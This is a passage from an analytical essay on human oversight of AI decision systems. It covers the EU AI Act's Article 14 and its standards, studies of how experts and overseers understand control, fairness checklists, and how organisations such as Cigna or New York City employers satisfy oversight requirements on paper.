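The EU's AI Act became binding law in 2024. Article 14 requires "human oversight" of high-risk AI systems, such as programs that screen job applicants. The term refers to people monitoring a system and intervening in it. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes.

Paragraph 1 states the principle that providers must design a system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. Providers are the companies that develop a system, or have it developed, and sell it under their own name. The purpose, given in paragraph 2, is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Providers must consider foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use. Under paragraph 3, the oversight measures depend on the risk, the system's autonomy and its context. The provider can build them into the system or specify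 them for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

Paragraph 4 comes closest to a checklist. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the people overseeing it can, as appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its capacities and limits and monitor it for problems;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
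- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

For the hiring program, this means a recruiter must be able to understand what a score can and can't show, and to reject it. Article 14 does not set a minimum time per candidate or a rate at which recruiters should disagree with the scores. It covers what the system must enable people to do, while Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article requires the program to respond to moral reasons, so Article 14 covers ability and authority much better than tracking.

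Paragraph 5 contains a real rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The number of people is easy to check, but it does not ensure that any of them looks carefully. The exception also covers many of the situations in which a false match would do the most harm.

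The EU expects technical standards to make the principle easier to check. In 2023 the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards on subjects including human oversight. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system that follows the standard meets the requirements it covers. A provider may instead show compliance another way. The standards add a stage that Kaplow's contrast between before and after does not quite capture. The legislature adopts a principle, a committee of experts gives it content, and most companies then act on the committee's version. A committee that decided 30 seconds was enough to review a recommendation would be making a moral choice as well as a technical one.

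CEN and CENELEC missed the Commission's original deadline of April 2025 for the standards. In October 2025 they shortened their procedures to have the main standards available by the last quarter of 2026. Their draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-1, also covers logging and transparency. A finished standard gives no presumption of compliance until its reference appears in the Official Journal.

As adopted in 2024, the Act applied Article 14 to hiring programs and most other high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, and to AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. Because of the delay in the standards, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to move these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, so that companies would have the standards before they had to comply. The latest consolidated text of the Act gives the dates in force.

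### Principles with rules attached

For complex conduct, Braithwaite prefers a binding principle backed by non-binding rules that show what normally satisfies it. A person can therefore break a rule without doing wrong, or follow every rule and still violate the principle.

For the hiring program, the principle might be that a recruiter must be able to judge each recommendation on its merits. A rule could, for example, normally require at least five minutes per candidate and access to the full interview. A company that allows two minutes would have to record its reason, name the person who decided, and show that its recruiters still notice bad recommendations. A company that allows five minutes but punishes recruiters for disagreeing with the program would violate the principle despite following the rule. Combining the two keeps most of a rule's predictability, and an inspector knows where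 to start asking questions.

Article 14 and its technical standards have roughly this structure, since the principle is binding and the standards are voluntary. But the presumption of compliance gives the standards more weight than illustrations would have. A provider that follows them has little reason to ask whether oversight is effective in its own case. The presumption is not complete protection, because the Act lets authorities take action against a system that meets all the requirements but still presents a risk.

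A US Senate committee approved another mixture of rules and principles in June 2026, in its draft of the annual defence bill. The draft keeps the principle of "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds specific duties. The Arms Control Association reports that weapons would have to allow human supervision and intervention, include fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, give controllers adequate monitoring data, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. These duties are a minimum, so the principle still applies to a weapon that meets them all. The draft also prohibits using autonomy or AI for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Such decisions are extremely rare, but a fixed rule makes sense for them because a court ruling on how much human judgement was appropriate would come too late.

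Amoroso and Tamburrini make the rule binding by default and require an explanation for exceptions. A state that wanted less human control over a weapon would have to notify the other states, write the exception as a bridge rule, and give its ethical and legal reasons. The exception would apply only if the other states agreed. This is stricter than letting an organisation explain a departure it has already made, and it seems right for weapons, where the people harmed by a bad explanation will rarely be able to challenge it.

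An explanation is useful only if someone outside the organisation can read and reject it. Companies will want to protect trade secrets, and states will want to protect military ones. Turkey put on record that nothing in the UN experts' report should require states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. A state could justify some exceptions without such disclosures. For example, it could justify supervised autonomy for a ship's gun by showing that the gun fires only at incoming missiles on the open sea. To justify an exception for Brimstone, the state would have to reveal how large a kill box it allows and how it knows what is inside, and it may not want an enemy to learn either.

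## Can practitioners use the requirements?

Most of the people who apply requirements for human control, whether rules or principles, are engineers, managers and operators who have never read the philosophy behind them. Researchers have studied whether experts share an understanding of human control and how people cope when assigned to oversee an AI system, but they have hardly studied whether a development team can use something like the four properties to build a better system. The closest evidence comes from fairness checklists.

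### What experts mean by control

Two engineers who mean different things by "control" may tick the same item for different reasons. For a repertory grid study published in 2025, three researchers in the Netherlands and Australia interviewed 12 experts for two hours each to find out how much experts' ideas of control overlap. The group included four experts in human factors, four in engineering and AI, three philosophers and one person from the military, all with more than ten years' experience.

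The psychologist George Kelly proposed the repertory grid in 1955 to study how different people see the world. An interviewer shows someone three examples and asks how two of them are alike but different from the third. Given a cat, a dog and an elephant, a person might say that the cat and dog are suitable as pets but the elephant is not. This gives a scale with two opposite ends, called a construct, and the person then rates every example on it from 1 to 5. The method suits a disputed idea like control because the experts choose the scales themselves rather than react to the researchers' definition.

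The examples in this study were eight systems:

- an ordinary car;
- a remotely piloted Reaper drone;
- a munition that circles an area until it detects a particular radar;
- a hypothetical mini drone that kills a person whose face it recognises;
- a robot that carries out typed instructions;
- a robot teammate like the one in *Terminator*;
- a computer virus modelled on Stuxnet, which activates only on a specific target;
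- a program that spreads propaganda on social media.

The experts produced 156 constructs. Many were the same idea in different words, so the researchers grouped 111 by hand into 17 common constructs. Another 26 were unique to one person, and the researchers set aside the other 19 because their meaning was unclear. Autonomy, destructiveness, the timing of control and embodiment (whether a system is physical or virtual) came up most often. Even after the grouping, no construct came from all 12 experts.

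To measure the overlap between two experts, the researchers used the Jaccard index. If $A$ and $B$ are the two experts' sets of constructs, the index is

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

the number of constructs they share divided by the number that either of them used. It is 0 if they share nothing and 1 if their sets are identical. The average over all 66 possible pairs of experts was 0.1755. Two experts who each used ten constructs and had three in common would score about the same, since $3/17 \approx 0.176$.

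The overlap looks low, but the researchers had nothing to compare it with, because they knew of no other repertory grid study that had used the measure. The figure also depends on how they grouped the constructs, since merging more of them would generally have raised it. In the interviews, they asked for contrasts between systems, so two experts could list different contrasts without disagreeing about any system.

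The ratings are more worrying for anyone writing a checklist. Experts who used the same common construct sometimes rated the same systems quite differently on it, most of all for trust, team membership, moral sensitivity and training. "The operator has adequate training" looks like one of the safer items to put on a list, yet training was among the ideas that these experts applied least consistently. (Some of the disagreement may come from the grouping, if the researchers put together constructs that the experts meant differently.)

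The researchers also asked everyone to rate how morally permissible each system was. On average the experts judged the propaganda program the worst, followed by the mini drone, but their ratings varied widely. Some thought the mini drone highly immoral because its face recognition would be unreliable, while others saw no fundamental difference between it and the radar-seeking munition. Some considered the two robots more acceptable because people would work closely with them. Others objected that people could give these robots instructions too broad for anyone to notice their flaws. A checklist item asking whether a person works closely with the system would therefore reassure only some of these experts.

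The study included twelve people from two countries, and only one was from the military, so it cannot show how common any of these views is or whether philosophers as a group differ from engineers. But even these leading experts did not share a vocabulary, so people who write requirements should not assume one. The researchers turned the common constructs into a "design map" of choices that affect each other. For example, a covert drone must limit its radio signals, so it needs more autonomy. They offered the map as a practical guide for designers but did not test it with a design team.

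### People who know drivers

*A practitioner’s View of Driver Training for automated driving From Driving Examiners* (Heikoop, Calvert and colleagues, 2020) reports what the 11 Dutch driving examiners mentioned earlier said at a meeting of about two hours in September 2018. The researchers considered the definition of meaningful human control too scientific for the occasion, so they gave the examiners a more general explanation first. The discussion therefore provides little evidence about whether practitioners could work with tracking and tracing as the philosophers wrote them.

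The examiners easily found practical problems. They agreed unanimously that car makers should not expect ordinary drivers to monitor an automated system. Examiners monitor learner drivers as part of their own job, and they described this as very demanding and requiring extensive training. They teach and test people only on operating a car. They recommended abolishing levels 3 and 4 of the six-level driving automation scale from the engineering body SAE International, because they thought these levels turned the driver into a monitor. The objection fits level 2 better, where the driver must supervise the car constantly. At level 3 the driver only has to be ready to take over, and at level 4 the car does not rely on the driver at all.

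The examiners also agreed that cars often surprise their drivers. For example, a driver may leave a busy motorway after forgetting to switch off adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and slows for traffic ahead. Once the slip road is clear, the car speeds up. Some examiners thought drivers could learn how an automated car behaves only through repeated exposure, while others wanted training beforehand.

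The examiners' rejection of monitoring is useful evidence about the property of ability and authority because they do that kind of work themselves. In their view, most drivers could not do what a checklist item such as "the driver monitors the system at all times" would require. But this was one conversation, which Heikoop and colleagues reconstructed from minutes and the lead author's memory. They say the conclusions are their own, not the examiners'. They also did the theoretical work themselves, linking at least two of the six problems they had identified to tracking and the rest to tracing.

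*A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* (Calvert and Zgonnikov, 2025) describes a workshop with 11 invited experts from universities, applied research institutes, industry and government. After a presentation on meaningful human control, small groups discussed where control was lacking and what their organisations could do about it. The experts generally agreed that drivers often lack meaningful control of cars with level 2 or 3 automation. Drivers trust the automation too much and sometimes do not know which mode the car is in, which fits what Tesla drivers have told researchers in interviews.

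The experts also complained about the requirements themselves, saying that existing policies are often vague, that regulators interpret them differently, and that the law gives no clear guidance on how to build meaningful human control into a car or assess it. They proposed replacing the single driving test with repeated assessments, and creating a certification system that would re-examine a car when a software update changes its behaviour. They also wanted groups of manufacturers, regulators and researchers to work out good practice for one setting at a time, such as lorries or public transport.

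It is hard to tell how much the theory contributed to this. Calvert and Zgonnikov acknowledge that people could recognise these problems without considering meaningful human control, though they think the concept helps to identify and address them. The researchers related the problems to tracking and tracing afterwards, as was the case with the examiners. A second workshop on the same cars, without the opening presentation, would have been a useful comparison.

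### What overseers do with the job

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave 12 people an oversight task and then asked them to design a better interface for it. The participants were computer science students and psychology researchers who had marked student work before. Working in groups of three, they had 20 minutes to check an AI model's marks on two exercises with 41 student answers each, which left less than 15 seconds per answer. The experimenters told them that university regulations required a human to oversee the system.

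Most participants began by re-marking every answer and comparing their mark with the AI's. They later called this inefficient and the goal unachievable. Some felt useless or bored, and one felt guilty about taking points away from students. When they reflected on the task, they came up with other strategies, such as checking extreme or unusual answers, where they expected the AI to do worse, or looking for students it had wrongly failed. One participant, who had set out to protect students from wrongly failing, had a better experience than the others.

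Participants wanted to understand their role, understand the AI, contribute something meaningful, and have contact with other people and with the AI. Their paper prototypes show how much an interface can affect people's understanding of their role. One participant knew that the task was to oversee the AI but slipped back into marking because the answers looked like an ordinary exam. Two of the four groups deliberately left out a button for accepting or rejecting each mark and included only a button for finishing the whole task.

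Having to decide on every answer encouraged these participants to redo the AI's work, which is a problem for checklists because "a person approves each decision" is an obvious item to include. Removing the button may improve oversight, but it also removes the record of who approved each mark, which would help to provide the explicit links in the fourth property. The workshops cannot settle which matters more, because Faas and colleagues analysed what people said and drew, not how many marking errors they caught with each strategy.

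*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer study of eight tutors who oversaw an AI learning assistant as part of their jobs on a university statistics course. The assistant helped 159 students with their exercises, and each tutor read anonymised conversations and gave feedback on at least five a week. Over three months, the researchers attended 12 weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

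The tutors found the workload manageable and had plenty of freedom, but they found the task repetitive and did not know if it achieved anything. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of their feedback before it affected students, so the team used the feedback to change the assistant only once. The tutors also did not know what they were aiming for. One tutor noticed that they had criticised something in one chat and its opposite in another. Another said the tutors did not really know how the AI was supposed to behave.

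In week 9 the researchers made six changes. Tutors could now:

- filter the conversations and choose which to review;
- save a conversation for later;
- receive comments on their own feedback;
- share interesting cases with other tutors;
- send messages to students;
- see the assistant behave differently as a result of their feedback, with shorter explanations and hints that gave less away.

The tutors liked the filter and the sharing page best. By the end, all but one reported a greater sense of mastery, but they still doubted that their feedback mattered. The study cannot show which change helped or how long the benefit would last, because it had eight tutors, who tried six changes at once for only about three weeks.

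Its most important finding for written requirements is that an interface can show tutors where their judgements differ and help them discuss a common standard, but it cannot supply the standard. Somebody has to decide how the assistant ought to behave and take responsibility for that decision. Otherwise, whichever tutor opens a conversation makes the moral choice. The university could truthfully have ticked an item saying that trained people review the assistant's conversations every week, but would have struggled much more to say whose reasons the assistant was supposed to track.

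### Fairness checklists in technology companies

Development teams have more experience with checklists for fairness, which here means trying to stop AI systems from harming or disadvantaging particular groups. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), Madaio, Stark and colleagues developed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. They interviewed some of the practitioners about how they already dealt with fairness, then revised a draft checklist after each of two rounds of workshops.

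Many practitioners wanted a formal process. Work on fairness usually depended on individuals who cared about it, and they risked being seen as holding up the product. One said that the only way to raise a problem was to be an "annoying squeaky wheel". A checklist could give these people an official occasion to raise concerns. Another practitioner pointed out that teams short of time first drop whatever is not part of the official process.

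The same practitioners worried that a checklist would make fairness look like a matter of compliance. One thought that a numerical target would become "easy to game". The final checklist therefore sets no thresholds and uses verbs meant to start a discussion, such as "scrutinize" and "define". This makes it closer to a set of principles than to a list of yes/no items. Practitioners expected it to be particularly hard to consult the people a system affects and to monitor fairness after launch, and both tasks would matter just as much for meaningful human control.

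Designing a checklist with practitioners does not show that they can use it. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022) reported that there had been little research on how practitioners used the many software toolkits for fairness. In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* (2024), Madaio, Chen and colleagues interviewed 13 practitioners from seven organisations and asked them to adapt the checklist to their own projects. Only three had used it before, so most of the others were describing what they would do.

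Adapting the checklist was a job in itself. Someone had to remove irrelevant items, add legal requirements for the field, fit the rest into the team's schedule and turn each item into a task. One practitioner loved an item about who gains or loses power because of a system, but expected colleagues to ask what they were supposed to do about it. Most practitioners thought the product or project manager should adapt the checklist. They were much less sure who should decide that an item was complete, and some wondered if the process needed a separate approver. Several thought the adaptation was worthwhile in its own right, because it made a team talk about fairness early and gave its members a common language.

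Anyone who uses a checklist for human control has to do the same work. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) sets out guiding questions for applying the EU AI Act to hiring software built on large language models. One question is who is responsible for human oversight, which a company can answer with a name. Another is whether the overseers are "adequately trained" to recognise the risks. Someone has to decide what counts as adequate, and the repertory grid study gives little reason to expect experts to agree.

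### The missing trial

No published trial appears to have compared the results of development teams that used the four properties with those of other teams. The nearest work tests finished systems. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) warns that without evaluation it remains unclear whether meaningful human control can be achieved in practice, and compares two ways for a driver and a car to share the steering. Such a comparison can show whether drivers have control with a particular design, but not whether the properties would help a team design a good system.

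A cheap first step would be to give 20 engineers the same description of a hiring program and ask each separately how fully the program has each property. If their answers differed widely, the wording of the properties would need revising before anyone paid for a larger trial.

In the larger trial, the organisers would randomly assign teams to three groups, and every team would build the same hiring program from the same brief. The first group would receive the four properties as Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe them, and the second would receive a yes/no checklist based on them. The third would receive neither, but would spend the same number of hours discussing the ethics of the program. The third group is necessary because the discussion may produce most of the benefit, as some of the practitioners who adapted the fairness checklist suspected.

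The organisers would hide faults in the brief. The checklist would cover some of them, such as a pass mark that nobody is responsible for, but not others, such as performance reviews that favour employees who resemble their managers. Assessors who did not know which group a team belonged to would count the faults each team found and fixed. Recruiters from outside the teams would then use the finished programs, and the organisers would record how many wrongful rejections the recruiters noticed and reversed.

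Such a trial would be expensive, and with ten teams in each group it could detect only a large difference. But it would help locate the problem. If both groups fixed the listed faults but only the teams with the full text caught the unlisted ones, that would be good evidence that converting the text into a checklist had lost something important. If both groups missed the unlisted faults, the problem would more likely lie in the properties themselves or the teams' training, and a better checklist probably would not fix it.

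## How can an organisation comply without giving anyone control?

Most of the practitioners in these studies wanted to do well but were unsure how. An organisation that only wants to pass has an easier task, because it can often satisfy a requirement for human control just by adding a human. Box-ticking may be strategic or sincere. In strategic gaming, someone knows that an arrangement gives nobody control and keeps it because it passes. In sincere routine, everyone means to exercise control, but workload, habit or a well-meant redesign leaves them with none. An inspector may not be able to tell which is happening, but the remedy depends on it. A fine may deter a company that is gaming a requirement, but it does little for a reviewer who has unknowingly stopped noticing mistakes.

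### Claims denied in 1.2 seconds

In many US states, a health insurer may reject a claim on medical grounds only after a company doctor has reviewed it. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum examined internal records of one large insurer, Cigna. Over two months in 2022, its doctors used a system called PXDX to deny more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

The system compares the diagnosis on a claim with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for that diagnosis. If the test or treatment claimed is not on the list, the software marks the claim for denial, and a doctor signs the denials in batches. Former employees said the doctors did this without opening the patients' files, and one said 50 denials took about 10 seconds. The doctors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases, and one of them denied 121,000 claims in two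 months.

Denying 300,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours of doctors' time. Spending five minutes on each would take 25,000 hours, enough to occupy about 78 full-time doctors for the two months. Alan Muney, whose team created the system, said that reviewing each denial by hand would mean hiring many more doctors. Cigna also expected only 5% of patients to appeal. One patient who appealed was Nick van Terheyden, whose doctor had ordered a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside doctor then read the medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

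Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete", said it built the system to pay faster for certain routine screenings, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. The reporters could not find out how many claims the system approved. But the denial figures come from Cigna's own records, and no doctor can assess a case in 1.2 seconds, even with the file open.

The system's design looks strategic. A former official who helped conceive it said the team thought it might fall into a legal grey zone, though Cigna's lawyers then approved it. A doctor who joined years later may have seen batch signing as an ordinary part of the job. People can follow an arrangement as routine even if its designers set it up to game the rules.

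### Imitating the four properties

Cigna's arrangement only appeared to have the property of ability and authority. A doctor could presumably refuse to sign a denial, but had no time to find a reason to. This is probably the most common imitation of control, because an organisation can produce it without deceit, by letting the number of cases grow faster than the number of staff. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Ben Green, a professor of public policy, says the people who oversee algorithms such as Gmail's spam protection are on a tight schedule and have many cases to review.

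A company can also give reviewers enough time but make it harder and riskier for them to disagree. Suppose a recruiter can accept the hiring program's rejection of a candidate with one click, but has to write a page and get her manager's signature to reverse it. Everyone will know she chose the candidate if he is hired and does badly, but nobody will find out if she accepts the rejection of an excellent one. She therefore has good reasons never to use her formal authority to override the program. Her manager may have meant no harm, since asking for written reasons sounds like good practice.

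Operators can also lose authority through engineering changes made in good faith. Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, notes that developers test a weapon together with its operators and, when the results disappoint, often change what the operators see. For example, a program might rate how likely an object is to be a legitimate target. In testing, operators distrust a correct rating whenever something nearby looks like a school bus but isn't one. The developers remove the misleading detail from the screen, and the operators' answers improve. Davidovic doubts that operators exercise meaningful control once developers have tuned a system to make them accept its judgement, and warns of "pretend human control". The change may still be right, because the detail did mislead people, but it could also hide a real school bus in a case that the tests did not include.

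An organisation can present training records in place of compatible representations. A company may buy an hour's course on automation bias because an auditor will ask for the certificates. A company that buys the same course in good faith may get much the same result, because training does not remove automation bias, according to Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). David Abbink, one of the Delft researchers behind the four properties, recommends that teams developing a system explicitly discuss how everyone involved understands it. He says in TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don’t become a machine's moral crumple zone* (2023) that this does not happen automatically.

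An organisation can easily imitate a moral operational design domain by drawing it so wide that nothing falls outside it. "The program may be used for any vacancy for which a manager considers it suitable" is a written domain, but no use that a manager has approved could violate it. A company's lawyers might choose that wording so that the company never breaks its own rules. A development team might write something similar by listing what the software can do and assuming all of it is acceptable. In either case, an inspector could ask the company to name a vacancy for which it has refused to use the program.

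Explicit links need records, but a record has no effect until someone reads it and can act on it. A hiring program could log every score for years without anyone being assigned to look for patterns. Records can also be poor from the start. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Two days before the meltdown, a maintenance worker wrongly left a valve closed after a routine test. It later emerged that managers had been saving time and money by having workers cut corners when testing valves and documenting the tests.

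### The moral crumple zone

The fourth property also requires people who are aware of their responsibility, and an organisation can appear to meet this requirement by naming someone to take the blame. Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technological system, even though the operator had only limited control over it.

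Elish's main example is the control room at Three Mile Island. A relief valve had jammed open and was letting cooling water drain away. The operators had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so they had to infer it from another tank, which remained full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. Elish does not deny that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that this account left out the people who designed the control room, the managers who had ignored recurring problems with the filters, and the regulators who had overlooked valve maintenance.

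Elish writes that a moral crumple zone can arise by accident or on purpose. A manufacturer may write "the driver is responsible at all times" in the manual to avoid lawsuits. But people also tend to blame the nearest person without encouragement. Abbink reports that in simulation studies of automated driving, people held the driver responsible even when they knew the driver could not reasonably be held to account. A company that sincerely asks "who was in charge?" after each accident may therefore create a moral crumple zone too.

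This imitation of control violates the ordering of ability, authority and responsibility, because the named person has more responsibility than ability. An inspector who checks only that every system has a responsible person will miss the problem. The inspector also needs to ask what that person could have done in the last few cases that went wrong.

### Override rates and Goodhart's law

An inspector who suspects rubber-stamping might count how often reviewers disagree with the software. Green discusses guidance that works roughly this way, treating a decision as automated in practice if the reviewer agrees with the algorithm too often. A very low override rate is a useful clue, but it becomes less useful if reviewers know that someone will judge them by it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops measuring well once people make it a target.

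Suppose a program makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. A careful reviewer corrects 40 of the 50 and mistakenly overrides 10 good recommendations, so she overrides 5% of the total. A regulator notices that careful reviewers override about 5% and makes this the minimum. A reviewer in a hurry then overrides every twentieth recommendation without reading any of them. On average, the results are:

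| Type of review | Overrides | Program's mistakes corrected | New mistakes | Mistakes remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Careful review | 50 | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| Every twentieth overridden unread | 50 | 2.5 | 47.5 | 95 |

Both reviewers meet the target exactly, but the one in a hurry leaves almost twice as many mistakes as the program would have made alone.

The target also penalises improvements to the program. If the developers reduce its mistakes from 50 to 10, the careful reviewer will correct about 8 of them and still mistakenly override about 10 good recommendations, so her override rate will fall to 1.8%. To get back to 5% she would need another 32 overrides, and at least 30 of them would be new mistakes, because only 2 wrong recommendations are left. A company that set a maximum override rate, perhaps to save time, would instead encourage reviewers to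 let mistakes through.

The override rate is still worth collecting if it is used only to prompt someone to look at a sample of the decisions, but it causes problems when it is used to decide who passes.

### Why a token human is worth paying for

European data protection law gives organisations a reason to add a human who does very little. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions, but under most of them a person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision. These protections do not apply if a human genuinely takes part in making the decision.

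A lender that wants to avoid these duties could therefore pay someone to approve whatever its software recommends. At €30 an hour, a clerk who approves a decision every 3 seconds costs 2.5 cents per decision. The applicant could end up worse off than under full automation, with no careful review and fewer rights.

The lender could truthfully call the clerk a human in the loop. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define the term as someone whose contribution the process needs to produce a decision. A mandatory sign-off meets this definition "however routine" it is. They stress that occupying this position is not enough for effective oversight, which also requires ability, information and authority.

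Regulators and courts have narrowed the loophole. The UK's data protection regulator says human input must be meaningful. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. A bank that relies heavily on the score therefore cannot count on avoiding Article 22 by having an employee sign the final letter. But somebody still has to find out what the employee does, and an applicant who receives a signed letter has little reason to suspect that nobody read the application.

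### Whether a weak safeguard is worse than none

Green argues that weak oversight is harmful as well as ineffective. He surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and found that they depend on people being able to provide it, though the evidence suggests that they mostly cannot. When critics say that an algorithm is biased or inaccurate, an agency can reply that a human makes the final decision, and so win approval for an algorithm that it could not have defended on its merits. If the algorithm later harms someone, the agency and the vendor can use the operator as a moral crumple zone, blaming them for not catching the mistake.

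The argument depends on what the agency would have done without the oversight policy. The policy made things worse if the agency would have abandoned the algorithm, but if it would have used the algorithm with no human reviewer, even a poor one might have caught some errors. Green's remedy, which suits either case, moves the burden of proof from the operator to the institution. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the justification and evidence, and reject the proposal before the agency adopts the system.

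Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) make a related complaint in *Humanwashing*. Just as companies accused of greenwashing make their products sound better for the environment than they are, people engaged in humanwashing use phrases such as "human in the loop" to make an AI system sound safe without disclosing what the human does. The paper cites a review of more than a hundred studies, which found that humans and AI together performed worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The review found losses in making decisions and gains in creating things. Adding a person therefore does not guarantee better decisions, although accuracy is only one purpose of human control.

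They advise readers to ask what effect the human is supposed to have on the decisions, and what evidence there is for it. If the human has no evident effect, they consider the claim likely to be humanwashing. That accusation is too hasty, because someone reviewing a very accurate program's decisions will rarely change any of them, and a company may sincerely believe that its reviewers help. But the questions are good, and a company that has never looked for the evidence should not advertise the human as a safeguard.

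### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly independent bias audit and to notify candidates. Whether the law applies depends on how much control humans have, although it does not require human control. It covers a tool only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Fisher Phillips, a law firm, says that employers can properly consider themselves not covered if human managers play the predominant role. This creates the same kind of incentive as the word "solely" in the GDPR.

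For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. When the researchers wrote to employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer had published an audit with a disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Two companies could use the same program and have different legal obligations, depending on how they describe their own decision-making, and no outsider can check the description. The study calls this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation. Missing audits can also have innocent explanations. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some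 employers had stopped using such tools. By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) could still find only 44 public audit reports.

The published audits also look suspiciously good. They report impact ratios, which compare how often a tool selects different groups. If it selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Under US employment rules, a ratio below 0.8 can prompt an investigation for discrimination, though the New York law sets no minimum. Only 9 of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. Goodhart's law would predict this pattern, but the researchers could not rule out measurement errors or unusually fair tools.

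The city was not checking closely either. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the agency that enforces the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the agency had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The agency had a formal workbook for these reviews but had not used it, so a checklist might well have helped here. The agency seems to have been following a routine sincerely, and nothing in this account suggests that it was gaming anything.

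### Are principles harder to game?

Principles are not clearly better than rules at preventing such cases. Nobody could call a 1.2-second review "meaningful", but Cigna used its system for more than a decade while already subject to principles. California requires insurers to conduct a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of claims, and Maryland requires their doctors to be objective and flexible. In New York, the imprecise definition of a covered tool gave employers much of their room to exempt themselves.

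Companies exploit rules and principles differently. A rule that a doctor must spend at least a minute on each denial would have made Cigna's batches plainly unlawful, but a doctor could satisfy it by leaving a file open and looking away. A principle would cover that trick too, but a company can interpret it generously until a court or regulator disagrees. Still, the principle allowed Maryland officials to say that rubber-stamping would be hard to reconcile with the law, even though no rule set a minimum review time. This is another reason to attach rules to a principle, as Braithwaite recommends, but neither will work unless someone checks what people actually do.

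### What exposes paper compliance

Some evidence supports the use of unannounced tests. The Comptroller's auditors called the city's hotline, posing as people with a question about automated hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the responsible agency. The auditors would not have learned this from a document describing the complaints procedure. An inspector could similarly test a hiring program by submitting an invented candidate's application that the program will wrongly reject, and checking whether a recruiter notices.

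Outsiders also found what insiders had missed, as the Comptroller's 17 potential problems and van Terheyden's appeal show. But an outsider whom the company chooses and pays may not be independent enough. *Null Compliance* cites research on air pollution that found false data from third-party auditors as well as from the firms. An employer that can decide whether to publish an audit can hide an honest one. It would be safer if the regulator chose the auditor and received the report directly.

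Seeding errors is promising but has less evidence behind it. The organisation inserts known mistakes into a reviewer's work, as airports do when they add images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. With 20 wrong recommendations hidden among 2,000, the careful reviewer from the earlier example would catch about 16, while the one who overrides every twentieth recommendation would catch about 1. The test would distinguish two reviewers with identical override rates. The seeded cases would have to look real, and someone would have to remove them before they affected anybody. There is little evidence yet on how well this works for people who oversee AI systems, and reviewers might learn to spot the planted cases and ignore the rest.

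Legal liability can discourage employers from complying as well as encourage them. The New York law allows fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day, or about $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published audit with a low impact ratio could serve as evidence in one. Lawyers may therefore advise an employer that breaking the disclosure law is the lesser risk. Legislators could reduce this incentive by protecting employers who publish a bad result and fix the problem, or by making it more expensive to publish nothing.

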